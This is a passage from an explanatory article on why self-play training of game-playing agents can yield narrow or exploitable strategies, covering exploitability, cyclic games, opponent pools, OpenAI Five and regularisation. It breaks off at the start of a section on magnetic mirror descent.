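# Why self-play training can produce narrow, exploitable strategies: opponent pools, league training and Elo ratings

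## What self-play is and what counts as a strong player

Self-play is a method of training a computer program to play a game by having it compete against copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error without being shown the correct moves. Researchers have used self-play to build some of the strongest known players of backgammon, chess and Go, and also use it for card games, fighting games and simulated sports. A program trained this way can win nearly all its games and still lose to a kind of opponent it never met in training. Whether it has such a weakness depends largely on which copies of itself it played.

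The program, or agent, observes the state of the game and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn a description of the position into a choice of move. From time to time the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Cohen (2020), in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, describes a football demo from the game-engine company Unity in which an agent gets +1 when its side scores, −1 when the other side scores, and a deduction of 0.0003 for every step of play to encourage it to score quickly. Board games usually give a reward only at the end, so the learning algorithm has to work out which of dozens of moves contributed to the result. Learning means adjusting the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more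 likely.

### One round of training

A self-play run repeats the same four steps, often for millions of games.

1. Choose an opponent. The training program picks a policy for the other side. This may be the agent's current policy or a snapshot (also called a checkpoint), which is a frozen copy of the agent from earlier in training. The policies available for this choice make up the opponent pool.
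2. Play. The two sides play a game, or a batch of games, while the program records positions, actions and rewards.
3. Update. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights. A snapshot's weights stay as they were.
4. Save. At set intervals the program stores a copy of the agent as a new snapshot, and it may drop an old one to make room.

The obvious opponent is the agent's current version, which some of the best-known systems use. But every update then changes the opponent along with the learner, whereas standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment's responses stay the same. In Cohen's tennis example, the same shot leads to a different situation as training goes on because the changed opponent returns the ball at a different angle and speed. If the opponent is frozen, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary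 one-player problem while it stays frozen. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws one past checkpoint at the start of each episode and holds it fixed until the end, with a setting that makes either recent or older opponents more likely to be drawn.

Self-play methods differ mostly in how they choose opponents and which policies they save. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes each method by its pool of saved policies (called a "menagerie" in the paper), a probability rule for drawing opponents from the pool, and a gate that determines which snapshots enter it. In naive self-play, the oldest method, the opponent is always the latest policy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the single rule with a table in which each policy's row gives its probabilities of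 facing the others, so the same description covers several agents training at once. Unity's toolkit has four settings for these choices: how often to save a snapshot, how often to switch opponents, how many snapshots to keep, and the probability of playing against the current policy.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

Self-play is almost as old as artificial intelligence research. In a 1959 article on his checkers program at IBM, Arthur Samuel reported that early attempts to have the program learn while playing both sides had gone poorly, so he split it into two players. "Alpha" adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while "Beta" kept one formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks triggered a drastic change to Alpha's formula. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon,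 a neural network that started from random weights and learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, recounts that its first games could last thousands of moves, but a later version, with some hand-made features added, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning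 Algorithm*, report that it won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against the leading program Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best version so far, which a new version replaced only after winning 55% of an evaluation match. AlphaZero dropped that test and always played against its latest version.

### Why researchers use it

Self-play gives a learner an opponent at about its own level, and that opponent improves as the learner does. A far stronger opponent leaves the learner with nothing but losses, while a far weaker one rewards habits that fail against anybody better. Cohen gives the example of a beginner at tennis, who learns little from playing a newborn child or Novak Djokovic because neither gives the beginner a rally. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, describes self-play as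 a moving curriculum, with weak opponents early and stronger ones later. No human has to write the curriculum or decide when to move up a level.

Self-play also needs no records of human play. Such records can be expensive or unreliable, and a program that copies them may never get much better than the people who made them. The AlphaGo Zero team tested this by training a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. For some thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts answered certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting, so a program that learned from their games would presumably have learned to slot. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting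 had almost vanished from competition.

### Best responses and exploitability

Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A best response to a policy is one that scores highest against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an agent that always plays rock is to always play paper, which wins every game. If the agent instead picks each move at random with equal probability, any opponent will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and tie a third, for an average score of 0. When both players use this even mixture, neither can do better by switching to another policy. A pair of policies with this property, whether randomised or not, is called a Nash equilibrium. The average score at equilibrium is the value of the game,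 which in rock-paper-scissors is 0 for both players.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win from the policy, beyond the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here π is the agent's policy, u(σ, π) is the average score an opponent σ gets against it, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. The table shows the calculation for three agents, and its middle columns give the opponent's average score.

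| Agent's policy | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A third of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three columns of opponents are enough because an opponent that mixes its moves earns a weighted average of the three scores in the row, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Nobody can list every possible opponent this way in chess or poker, so researchers usually estimate exploitability by freezing the agent and training a new opponent against it. The new opponent's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist.

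A player with zero exploitability cannot be beaten on average, but may still win much less from weak opponents than a player who targets their mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture averages 0 against "always rock", while "always paper" averages 1. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) seeks this extra profit in poker by training an agent against deliberately flawed players as well as strong versions of itself. It assumes that the flawed players do not adapt. This matters because "always paper" loses every game once the rock player switches to scissors.

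### Three meanings of "strong"

People call a game-playing agent strong for at least three different reasons, and they often slide from one to another without saying so.

A player may count as strong because it beats its own past versions. Self-play trains for this, and the training run itself produces the evidence, but that evidence can mislead. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network by a very simple form of self-play. They added random noise to the champion's weights, had the altered copy challenge the champion, and moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's if the challenger won three games out of four. As an outside check, they tested the network against PUBEVAL, a good public program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Over the first 20,000 rounds, the network's losses to PUBEVAL fell from 100%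 to about 67%. Its results against PUBEVAL then began to worsen, even though challengers were succeeding more and more often. Pollack and Blair suspected that challengers were winning by luck, since four games are too few to separate two nearly equal players, and that the champion could therefore drift. They made challengers win five games out of six, and later seven out of eight, and the network eventually won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL.

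An agent may instead count as strong because it does well against a varied field of opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this as the average score against a bot drawn at random from a fixed collection. The same two players meet many times in a row, which makes the game less trivial because each can look for patterns in the other's moves. The average depends on which opponents are in the field. For example, a player that always chooses paper looks unbeatable if its opponents all play rock. Elo ratings, which condense match results into one number per player, also depend on the field.

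An agent can also be strong in the sense that it is hard for any opponent to beat, meaning that its exploitability is low. The rock-paper-scissors benchmark measures this separately, using an agent's worst result against any bot in the collection. To check how much this misses, the researchers also trained eight learning agents against each bot and took the best result among them. On average, the most successful opponent in the collection beat a bot by about 75% as much as the best learning agent did. The two results were fairly close, but testing only against the collection could still understate how exploitable a bot was.

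Self-play trains an agent to beat its past versions. When does it also produce an agent that does well against a variety of opponents, or one that no opponent can reliably beat?

Doubts about self-play date back to its early successes. Tesauro thought that the dice had helped TD-Gammon by pushing it into positions it would not otherwise have reached. He warned that in a game without chance, a self-taught program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works well enough against itself. Pollack and Blair described another problem, in which the two copies of a program in effect collude by drawing every game or taking turns to lose. Neither copy then exposes the other's mistakes, so learning stops. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, cited here as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports tests of modern agents for the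 fighting game Street Fighter. The agents had learned to defend when a human attacked, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

AlphaGo Zero is the usual counterexample. Its team saw steady progress, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. But its final tournament was against six other programs, three of them versions of AlphaGo, and nobody had trained any of the six to look for its weaknesses. *GARIP* (2026) tested exploitability more directly. It trained agents on four games by several self-play methods, froze them, and then trained a new opponent against each. In one of the four games, plain self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only about a quarter of the time. The paper suggests that this is because training in this game does not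 cycle, as it can in games where strategies beat one another the way rock, paper and scissors do. Where plain self-play did cycle, the more elaborate method that *GARIP* proposes had the advantage.

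## Why beating the last version need not mean improving

Whether self-play cycles depends on how the results between different pairs of players fit together. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function φ that takes two agents and returns a score for the first. An agent here is a complete policy, such as one setting of a neural network's weights, and not a single move. For any two agents v and w,

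$$\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$$

because one side's gain is the other's loss. A positive score means that v beats w on average, a negative score means that it loses, and zero is a tie. The score can be the average result, with a win counting 1 and a loss −1, or it can be v's probability of winning minus one half.

### When one rating is enough

Suppose that every agent v has a fixed strength f(v) and that the score is simply the difference in strength:

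$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. The usual definition of transitivity requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Theirs also requires the margins to add up, so if A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 0.3, A must beat C by 0.5. It makes no difference whom an agent trains against in this kind of game, because changing the opponent only changes the constant subtracted from the agent's score, and the agent that does best against a novice also does best against a champion.

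Margins cannot add up without limit in real games, since no agent wins more than 100% of the time. A monotonic game allows for this by passing the difference in strength through an increasing function g, so that φ(v,w) = g(f(v) − f(w)). The Elo rating system does this with an S-shaped curve that turns a rating difference into a probability of winning. The stronger agent still beats every weaker one. Self-play works in monotonic games because an update that helps an agent against its latest copy must have raised its strength, which also helps it against every other opponent.

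Training against one weak opponent works badly in the same games. Most learning algorithms follow the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the weights change. The Elo curve is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, with a slope proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of winning. That product is 0.25 when the players are equal, about 0.01 when the learner wins 99% of its games, and about 0.001 at 99.9%. The agent may still have a great deal to learn, but improving hardly changes its results, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Self-play keeps P near one half, where the curve is steepest.

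The same pattern appeared in backgammon, with a learning method that uses no gradients. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, took three champions from their earlier self-play run, saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, and trained new networks against each as a fixed opponent. Against the weakest champion, the new networks learned quickly at first, then more slowly as their win rate rose. Against the strongest, they learned very slowly until their win rate approached 50%. Training against the learner's own current champion worked better than training against any of the three fixed champions.

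### Adding the cyclic part

In a monotonic game, an agent that beats a common opponent by more than another agent does must also beat that other agent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results that break this rule in simulated air hockey. One agent was trained by self-play and another only against a fixed baseline program. The second agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, a much larger margin than the self-play agent achieved, but lost to the self-play agent by 0.7 to 14.3. No single scale of strength fits those results, although the three players need not form a cycle, since the self-play agent may beat both of the others.

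Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they define is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Each agent's rating is its average score against the whole set of agents, and the differences between ratings give the transitive part. The remainder is the cyclic part. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's average is zero because its wins against some agents balance its losses to others.

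In a made-up example, agents A, B and C have ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. On top of the ratings, a rock-paper-scissors pattern helps A against B, B against C, and C against A.

| Match | Rating difference | Score with a cyclic part of 0.3 | Score with a cyclic part of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| B against C | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| C against A | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

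The three agents have the same ratings whether the cyclic part is 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.3, A beats both others and the ranking looks orderly, but at 0.5, C beats A and the agents form a cycle.

The ratings also depend on which agents are in the set. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have an average score of zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although the moves are as good as before.

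According to Balduzzi and colleagues, few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or cannot see everything, as in poker or the strategy game StarCraft. *A-PSRO* (2023) cites earlier work that likens the combination to a spinning top, with strength running up the axis and cycles running around it. The balance differs between games. *GARIP*, for example, found no cycling in a small game where players drop pieces into a 3-by-4 grid.

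### The disc game

The simplest continuous example of a cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc of radius 1, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and the score is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

For two agents on the rim, this equals the sine of the angle by which v lies clockwise from w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn behind it and loses to every agent less than half a turn ahead. The best response to any agent on the rim is the agent a quarter turn clockwise, which scores the maximum of 1.

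Start self-play at (1, 0) and let each new agent be the best response to the one before.

| Agent | Score against its predecessor | Score against the first agent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first agent | – | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) again | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Every agent beats its predecessor outright. But the third best response, (0, 1), loses outright to the agent that training started from, and the fourth is that agent again. Exploitability never falls, because each agent has an opponent that beats it by the maximum. The centre, (0, 0), scores zero against every opponent and so has an exploitability of zero. It is the game's Nash equilibrium, and self-play from the rim never gets closer to it.

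Smaller steps make the cycle harder to notice. Suppose each new agent lies only 10 degrees clockwise of the last and scores 0.17 against it. Over the first nine steps, the newest agent's score against the first agent also rises, from zero to a complete win, so anyone who stopped training there would see progress on both measures. The score against the first agent then falls to a tie after 18 steps and a complete loss after 27.

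Starting near the equilibrium does not help either. When an agent at w follows the gradient against a copy of itself, it moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, which always takes it slightly further out. If the step is η times its distance from the centre, that distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a full lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the agent about 37% further out. An agent's exploitability in this game equals its distance from the centre, so it becomes easier to exploit on every lap until it reaches the rim, even though each version has beaten the last.

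The disc game matters because other games contain it. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) show that essentially any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is a weighted sum of disc games, given suitable coordinates for the agents. This includes transitive games. If each agent v has the coordinates (f(v), 1), its score against w is f(v) − f(w). The agents then lie along a straight line rather than around a circle, so a learner can improve by moving along it in one direction.

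Lechon-Alonso and colleagues study the replicator dynamic, a standard model from biology in which a strategy spreads when it scores better than the population's average. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, the population cycles forever and keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. In other games, the population first loses the strategies that are worse than the alternatives, then cycles among the rest. Early training can therefore bring progress even in a game where later training brings none. The population's average over time approaches an equilibrium, but the population at any one moment may be far from it. These results describe an idealised population, and a neural network trained on noisy games may not follow them closely.

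*Reinforcement Learning* notes a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess, while in games with hidden information, such as poker, it may oscillate. But even when a perfect strategy exists, imperfect players can beat one another in cycles. Pollack and Blair thought that backgammon players formed many such cycles in practice. They were not sure that this was bad for learning, since the instability might also keep a small group of mediocre players from staying on top.

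### Cycling, forgetting and narrowing

A self-play agent can lack the answer to a strategy for three quite different reasons, and the literature often runs them together.

- Cycling means that training returns to old strategies, because each is the best reply to the one before.
- Forgetting means that the agent once had an answer to some strategy, stopped meeting that strategy, and lost the answer.
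- Narrowing means that the agent never learned the answer, because no opponent ever required it.

An agent for a fighting game might learn to block low kicks, so its opponents stop using them. Thousands of updates later, the agent might no longer be able to block them. This forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, and changes made for one can spoil its behaviour in another. In narrowing, the agent never learns the block because no opponent ever tries a low kick. Cycling depends on the game itself. For example, if a low guard leaves the agent open to high kicks and a high guard leaves it open to low ones, opponents always have a reason to switch and the agent always has a reason to follow.

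The disc game is a particularly clear example of how cycling differs from forgetting. The agent at (0, 1) loses to (1, 0), which an earlier agent had beaten, just as a forgetful agent might. Better memory could not have prevented this loss without making the agent weaker against another opponent, because any agent that beats one point on the disc loses to the opposite point. The best result a single agent can guarantee against every opponent is a tie. A fighter that forgot how to block low kicks, by contrast, could have kept that skill without hurting the rest of its play.

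| Failure | Did an earlier version have the answer? | Could one policy hold all the answers? | Would matches against old snapshots show the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Yes | No, it can at best avoid losing on average | Yes, if they span enough of the cycle |
| Forgetting | Yes | Often | Yes, if some snapshot still plays the old strategy |
| Narrowing | No | Often | Usually not, since no snapshot plays the strategy |

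In practice, forgetting and cycling often occur together. In its 2019 account of the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, Google DeepMind names forgetting as the best-known drawback of self-play and says it can leave an agent "chasing its tail". Its example is an agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, though such an agent would cycle even with a perfect memory. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes cyclic behaviour as a process in which agents may forget how to play against their earlier selves.

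Researchers in coevolution, who evolve competing programs by mutation and selection, drew finer distinctions. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists cycling and forgetting as separate failures. It also lists overspecialisation, in which an agent learns to beat only some of its opponents, and disengagement, in which the opponents are too weak or too strong for the agent to learn from them. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), cycling is more likely where strategies beat one another in circles, and disengagement is more likely where the rules favour one side. If the causes differ, fixing one failure may not fix another.

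### Narrowing without a cycle

A strategy can narrow even when training does not cycle, because an agent gets no training signal from situations that never arise. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) prove a precise version of this problem for learning from a fixed record of past games. They construct two games that differ in a single outcome. In both, one player picks a row and wants a high number, while the other picks a column and wants a low one.

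| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 in the first game, 1 in the second | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 against column 1 in the first game and row 2 against column 2 in the second. Suppose the record contains no plays of row 2 against column 1 but any number of plays of the other three combinations. The two games then produce identical records, so no algorithm can distinguish them, even with more data of the same kind. Whatever strategies an algorithm learns, best-responding opponents could gain a combined 0.25 or more in at least one of the two games.

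Cui and Du show that, to find an equilibrium, a learner needs records of each equilibrium strategy played against every possible opposing strategy. Records of two perfect players playing each other are not enough, because they don't show what would happen if either player deviated. The proof also covers turn-based games. A self-play agent generates its own games, so it could try the missing combinations of strategies, but until one of its copies does, it lacks the same information.

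The clearest experimental case comes from chess. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles chosen because chess programs handle them badly. One set consisted largely of Penrose positions, in which a program may predict a decisive result although correct play leads to a draw. AlphaZero solved 3.64% of this set. The researchers then trained a version that could begin some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions. This version still learned only by playing itself, without being given the solutions, and it solved 96.23%. On the other set, the same change raised the share solved from 11.76% to 76.47%.

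The result shows that both the learning algorithm and the network could master these positions, so the system had lacked experience of them. A cycle does not seem to be responsible either, since changing the starting positions repaired the weakness with self-play otherwise unchanged. Zahavy and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing opponents but found no substantial gain. They suggested that one possible reason is that chess is a transitive game, though this may be only roughly true.

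The agent did not generalize far from what it learned. After training from a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the remaining positions, but its solve rate was 11.76% when it was trained from one Penrose position and tested on another, less similar one. Training on a few unusual positions would therefore not have protected it against unusual positions in general. However, people had composed these puzzles to fool computers, and an opponent could exploit the weakness only by steering a real game into such a position.

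Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classic Japanese collection, is a similar example from Go. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about the self-taught Go program KataGo, reports that earlier programs failed almost completely on it. The problem contains very unusual shapes and requires such precise fighting that general knowledge helps little. Programs also have blind spots for particular shapes in ordinary games, where humans sometimes outplay programs that are otherwise far stronger.

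Two copies of an agent may keep to a small part of a game partly because an agent that plays the same way each time leads its opponent into the same positions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* suggests that the rigid rules of its fixed training opponent kept returning the card game to situations those rules favour. Epstein, in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, found that repeatedly leading a program down the same lines prepared it too narrowly for real competition, even when those lines were good. Random variety was also unreliable preparation, and a program that directed its own training could overlook important situations.

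Pollack and Blair gave a second reason, which is that a player can benefit from narrowing its play. In their backgammon experiment, a champion kept its place as long as challengers found no weakness in it. A champion can survive by fixing its weaknesses, but it is easier to adopt a style that keeps the game out of the areas where it is weak. Once both sides have settled into such a style, neither gains by leaving it. Pollack and Blair called the result a "mediocre stable state".

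Like Tesauro, Pollack and Blair credited the dice with keeping backgammon out of the mediocre stable state, but they also credited how long the outcome of a game stays uncertain. When their network played itself, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes the mediocre stable state as a cycle in which populations repeatedly adopt the same few solutions. Pollack and Blair's account doesn't require a cycle, and an agent may stay narrow because it has stopped changing.

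### What a pool of opponents can hide

An incomplete opponent pool can also hide a cycle. If a pool contains only rock and paper, paper wins every game between them, and rock looks safe to abandon because the pool has no scissors for it to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any agent that appears worse than another may belong to a cycle that the pool shows only in part.

A bigger pool does not remove the problem. In the disc game with steps of 10 degrees, if the first 18 agents all play each other, every later agent beats every earlier one, just as in a game with no cycles. But the 19th agent ties with the first, and the 20th loses to it.

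The size of the margins gives some warning of a cycle. In a strictly transitive game, the margin of A over B plus that of B over C must equal the margin of A over C. Among the 18 agents, the sums are too large: nine steps of 0.17 add up to about 1.56, but the agent nine steps on beats the first by only 1. This mismatch does not prove that a cycle exists, because a game that is only monotonic also breaks the rule as win rates level off near 100%. A stronger sign is that the newest agents beat the first one by less and less, which cannot happen in a monotonic game while strength is still rising.

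An agent that beats its earlier versions may be no stronger against opponents from outside its training pool. *BRExIt* (2022) compared three snapshots of a self-play agent for the board game Connect Four, saved after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. Later snapshots consistently beat earlier ones, but two of the three were equally strong against a standard search algorithm. The paper suggests that an agent can improve against related versions by exploiting weaknesses that unrelated players do not have. This happened even though the training method already drew opponents from all past versions.

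A test of this kind can reveal a cycle or a gap, but if it finds neither, that result applies only to the opponents tested. Balduzzi and colleagues note that, without further assumptions about the game, no finite set of agents supports strong conclusions about agents outside it. They compare this to exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot know the value of actions it has not tried. They suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover the missing strategies, but they put no limit on how long that might take.

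## Training mostly against the latest model

The latest-model ratio is the share of training games that an agent plays against its current policy. AlphaZero's ratio is 1, while other systems also play some games against snapshots of earlier policies.

Playing most games against the latest model keeps the opponent at the learner's level, where a small improvement changes the win rate most. It also produces more data per game, because the learning algorithm can use both sides' moves when the current network plays both sides. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) does this for an online strategy game. A game against an earlier snapshot yields roughly half as much data, because the usual algorithms learn best from moves that the current network chose.

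Training mostly against the latest model has two drawbacks. The opponent changes with every update, and it offers little variety because it always shares the learner's habits. If the learner never sends an army around the flank, it never has to defend against that attack. Playing more games against older snapshots makes the opponent change more slowly and brings back earlier styles of play, which helps against forgetting and may dampen cycles. But it also uses up games on opponents that the learner may already beat easily, and it does little to broaden the learner's play, since a snapshot cannot play a strategy that the agent never learned.

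### OpenAI Five

The best-documented system with a high ratio is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a character, called a hero, with its own abilities, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the agent makes some 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single training run that lasted ten months. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that follows the gradient but limits how far one update can change the policy. The agent could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some tasks,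 such as the order in which heroes bought items.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent's play becomes narrow because it forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents. It forgets because beating its immediate predecessor takes only a few strategies.

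The past versions did not all get the same share of games. Each of the N snapshots in the pool had a quality score q, and the training program drew snapshot i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Every ten iterations, the program added the current agent to the pool and gave it the highest score then in the pool. If the agent lost to a snapshot, the snapshot's score stayed the same. If the agent won, the score fell:

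$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

Dividing by p corrects for how often the program draws each snapshot. A rarely drawn snapshot plays fewer games, but each loss lowers its score by more. So over many games, the rate at which a snapshot's score falls depends on the share of its games that the agent wins, not on how often they play.

Suppose the pool holds 100 snapshots with equal scores. Each has a 1% chance of selection, and its first loss lowers its score by 0.01. After about 10,000 games against the pool, a snapshot that always loses will be about one point behind a snapshot that always wins, and the program will draw it only 37% as often. The 20% of games played against past versions therefore shifts towards those that still beat the agent. Because scores never rise, a snapshot that the agent has forgotten how to beat regains its share only as the others'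 scores fall.

Berner and colleagues observed that the pool's make-up changed with how quickly the agent was improving. When it improved quickly, old snapshots soon dropped to very low scores. When progress slowed, the program drew opponents from a much wider range of past versions.

The team added variety beyond past versions by randomising the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. At one stage the agents had settled into moving as a group of five along a single path and fighting whoever came. Snapshots from the same period would presumably have done the same, so playing against them would not have broken the habit. The team began assigning heroes to random parts of the map and penalising them for leaving, although a later test found little benefit from this. It is unclear how much the 20% of games against past versions helped, because the paper's account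 of self-play does not compare that split with any other.

### What the public found

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then invited the public to play against it online. The company said beforehand that it knew clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one Dota bot, but that it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was.

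Between April 18 and 21, the agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 (99.4%) and losing 42. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing. Without them, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won at least once, but four of them accounted for at least 19 of the agent's 42 losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the most successful team won its ten games in a row using the same plan each time. Its players avoided group fights, attacked buildings along separate paths, killed the computer-controlled soldiers that would have helped the agent attack their base, and used invisibility to escape.

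This win was repeatable, and it took advantage of the agent's habits. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and that early in training it fell far behind when opponents avoided fights. Playing against copies of itself presumably gave it little practice against a team that refused to fight for a whole game. Self-play may not be the only cause, though. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called the scripted parts of the agent a clear weakness that training would not change, but thought the agent could learn to handle invisibility.

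OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the software. After two months, Rerun was beating OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of 1. Rerun was probably just the stronger player, and its wins don't reveal a particular weakness in OpenAI Five. But they do show that an agent can win 99% of its games against the public and still be almost maximally exploitable.

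### Why the latest policy goes in circles

OpenAI Five used its opponent pool to reduce the problems caused by training against the latest model. Other research tries to make a pool unnecessary by changing how the agent learns, so that the latest policy stops cycling.

The rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper scores best against a copy of this agent, so training makes it play paper more often. Once it plays a lot of paper, scissors scores best, and after that rock does, so each update corrects the latest imbalance but creates another.

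As in the disc game, small steps carry the policy slowly outwards. Suppose each update multiplies a move's probability by e raised to 0.1 times its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Near the equilibrium, a full lap takes about 109 updates and leaves the policy about 20% further from the equilibrium than it began. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter but never turn it inward. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) states that in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, naive self-play with gradient methods generally cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic.

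The remedy is regularisation, here a penalty for differing from a fixed reference policy. The penalty subtracts α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from the score of move a, where π(a) and ρ(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the reference policy play a, and α sets the penalty's strength. The table uses α = 0.1 and a reference policy that plays each move a third of the time.

| Move | Agent's probability | Score against a copy | Effect of the penalty | Total |
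|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Paper | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.03 | −0.22 |

The scores still push the policy around the circle, but the penalty makes the overused move less attractive and the underused moves more attractive, which pulls the policy towards the reference. This pull looks small next to the scores, but it is enough because the scores move the policy almost entirely around the circle, not towards or away from the centre. If the learner adds the penalty in the way described next, with the same step size of 0.1, each lap ends about 59% closer to the equilibrium.

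### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning...*, turned this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Its update is

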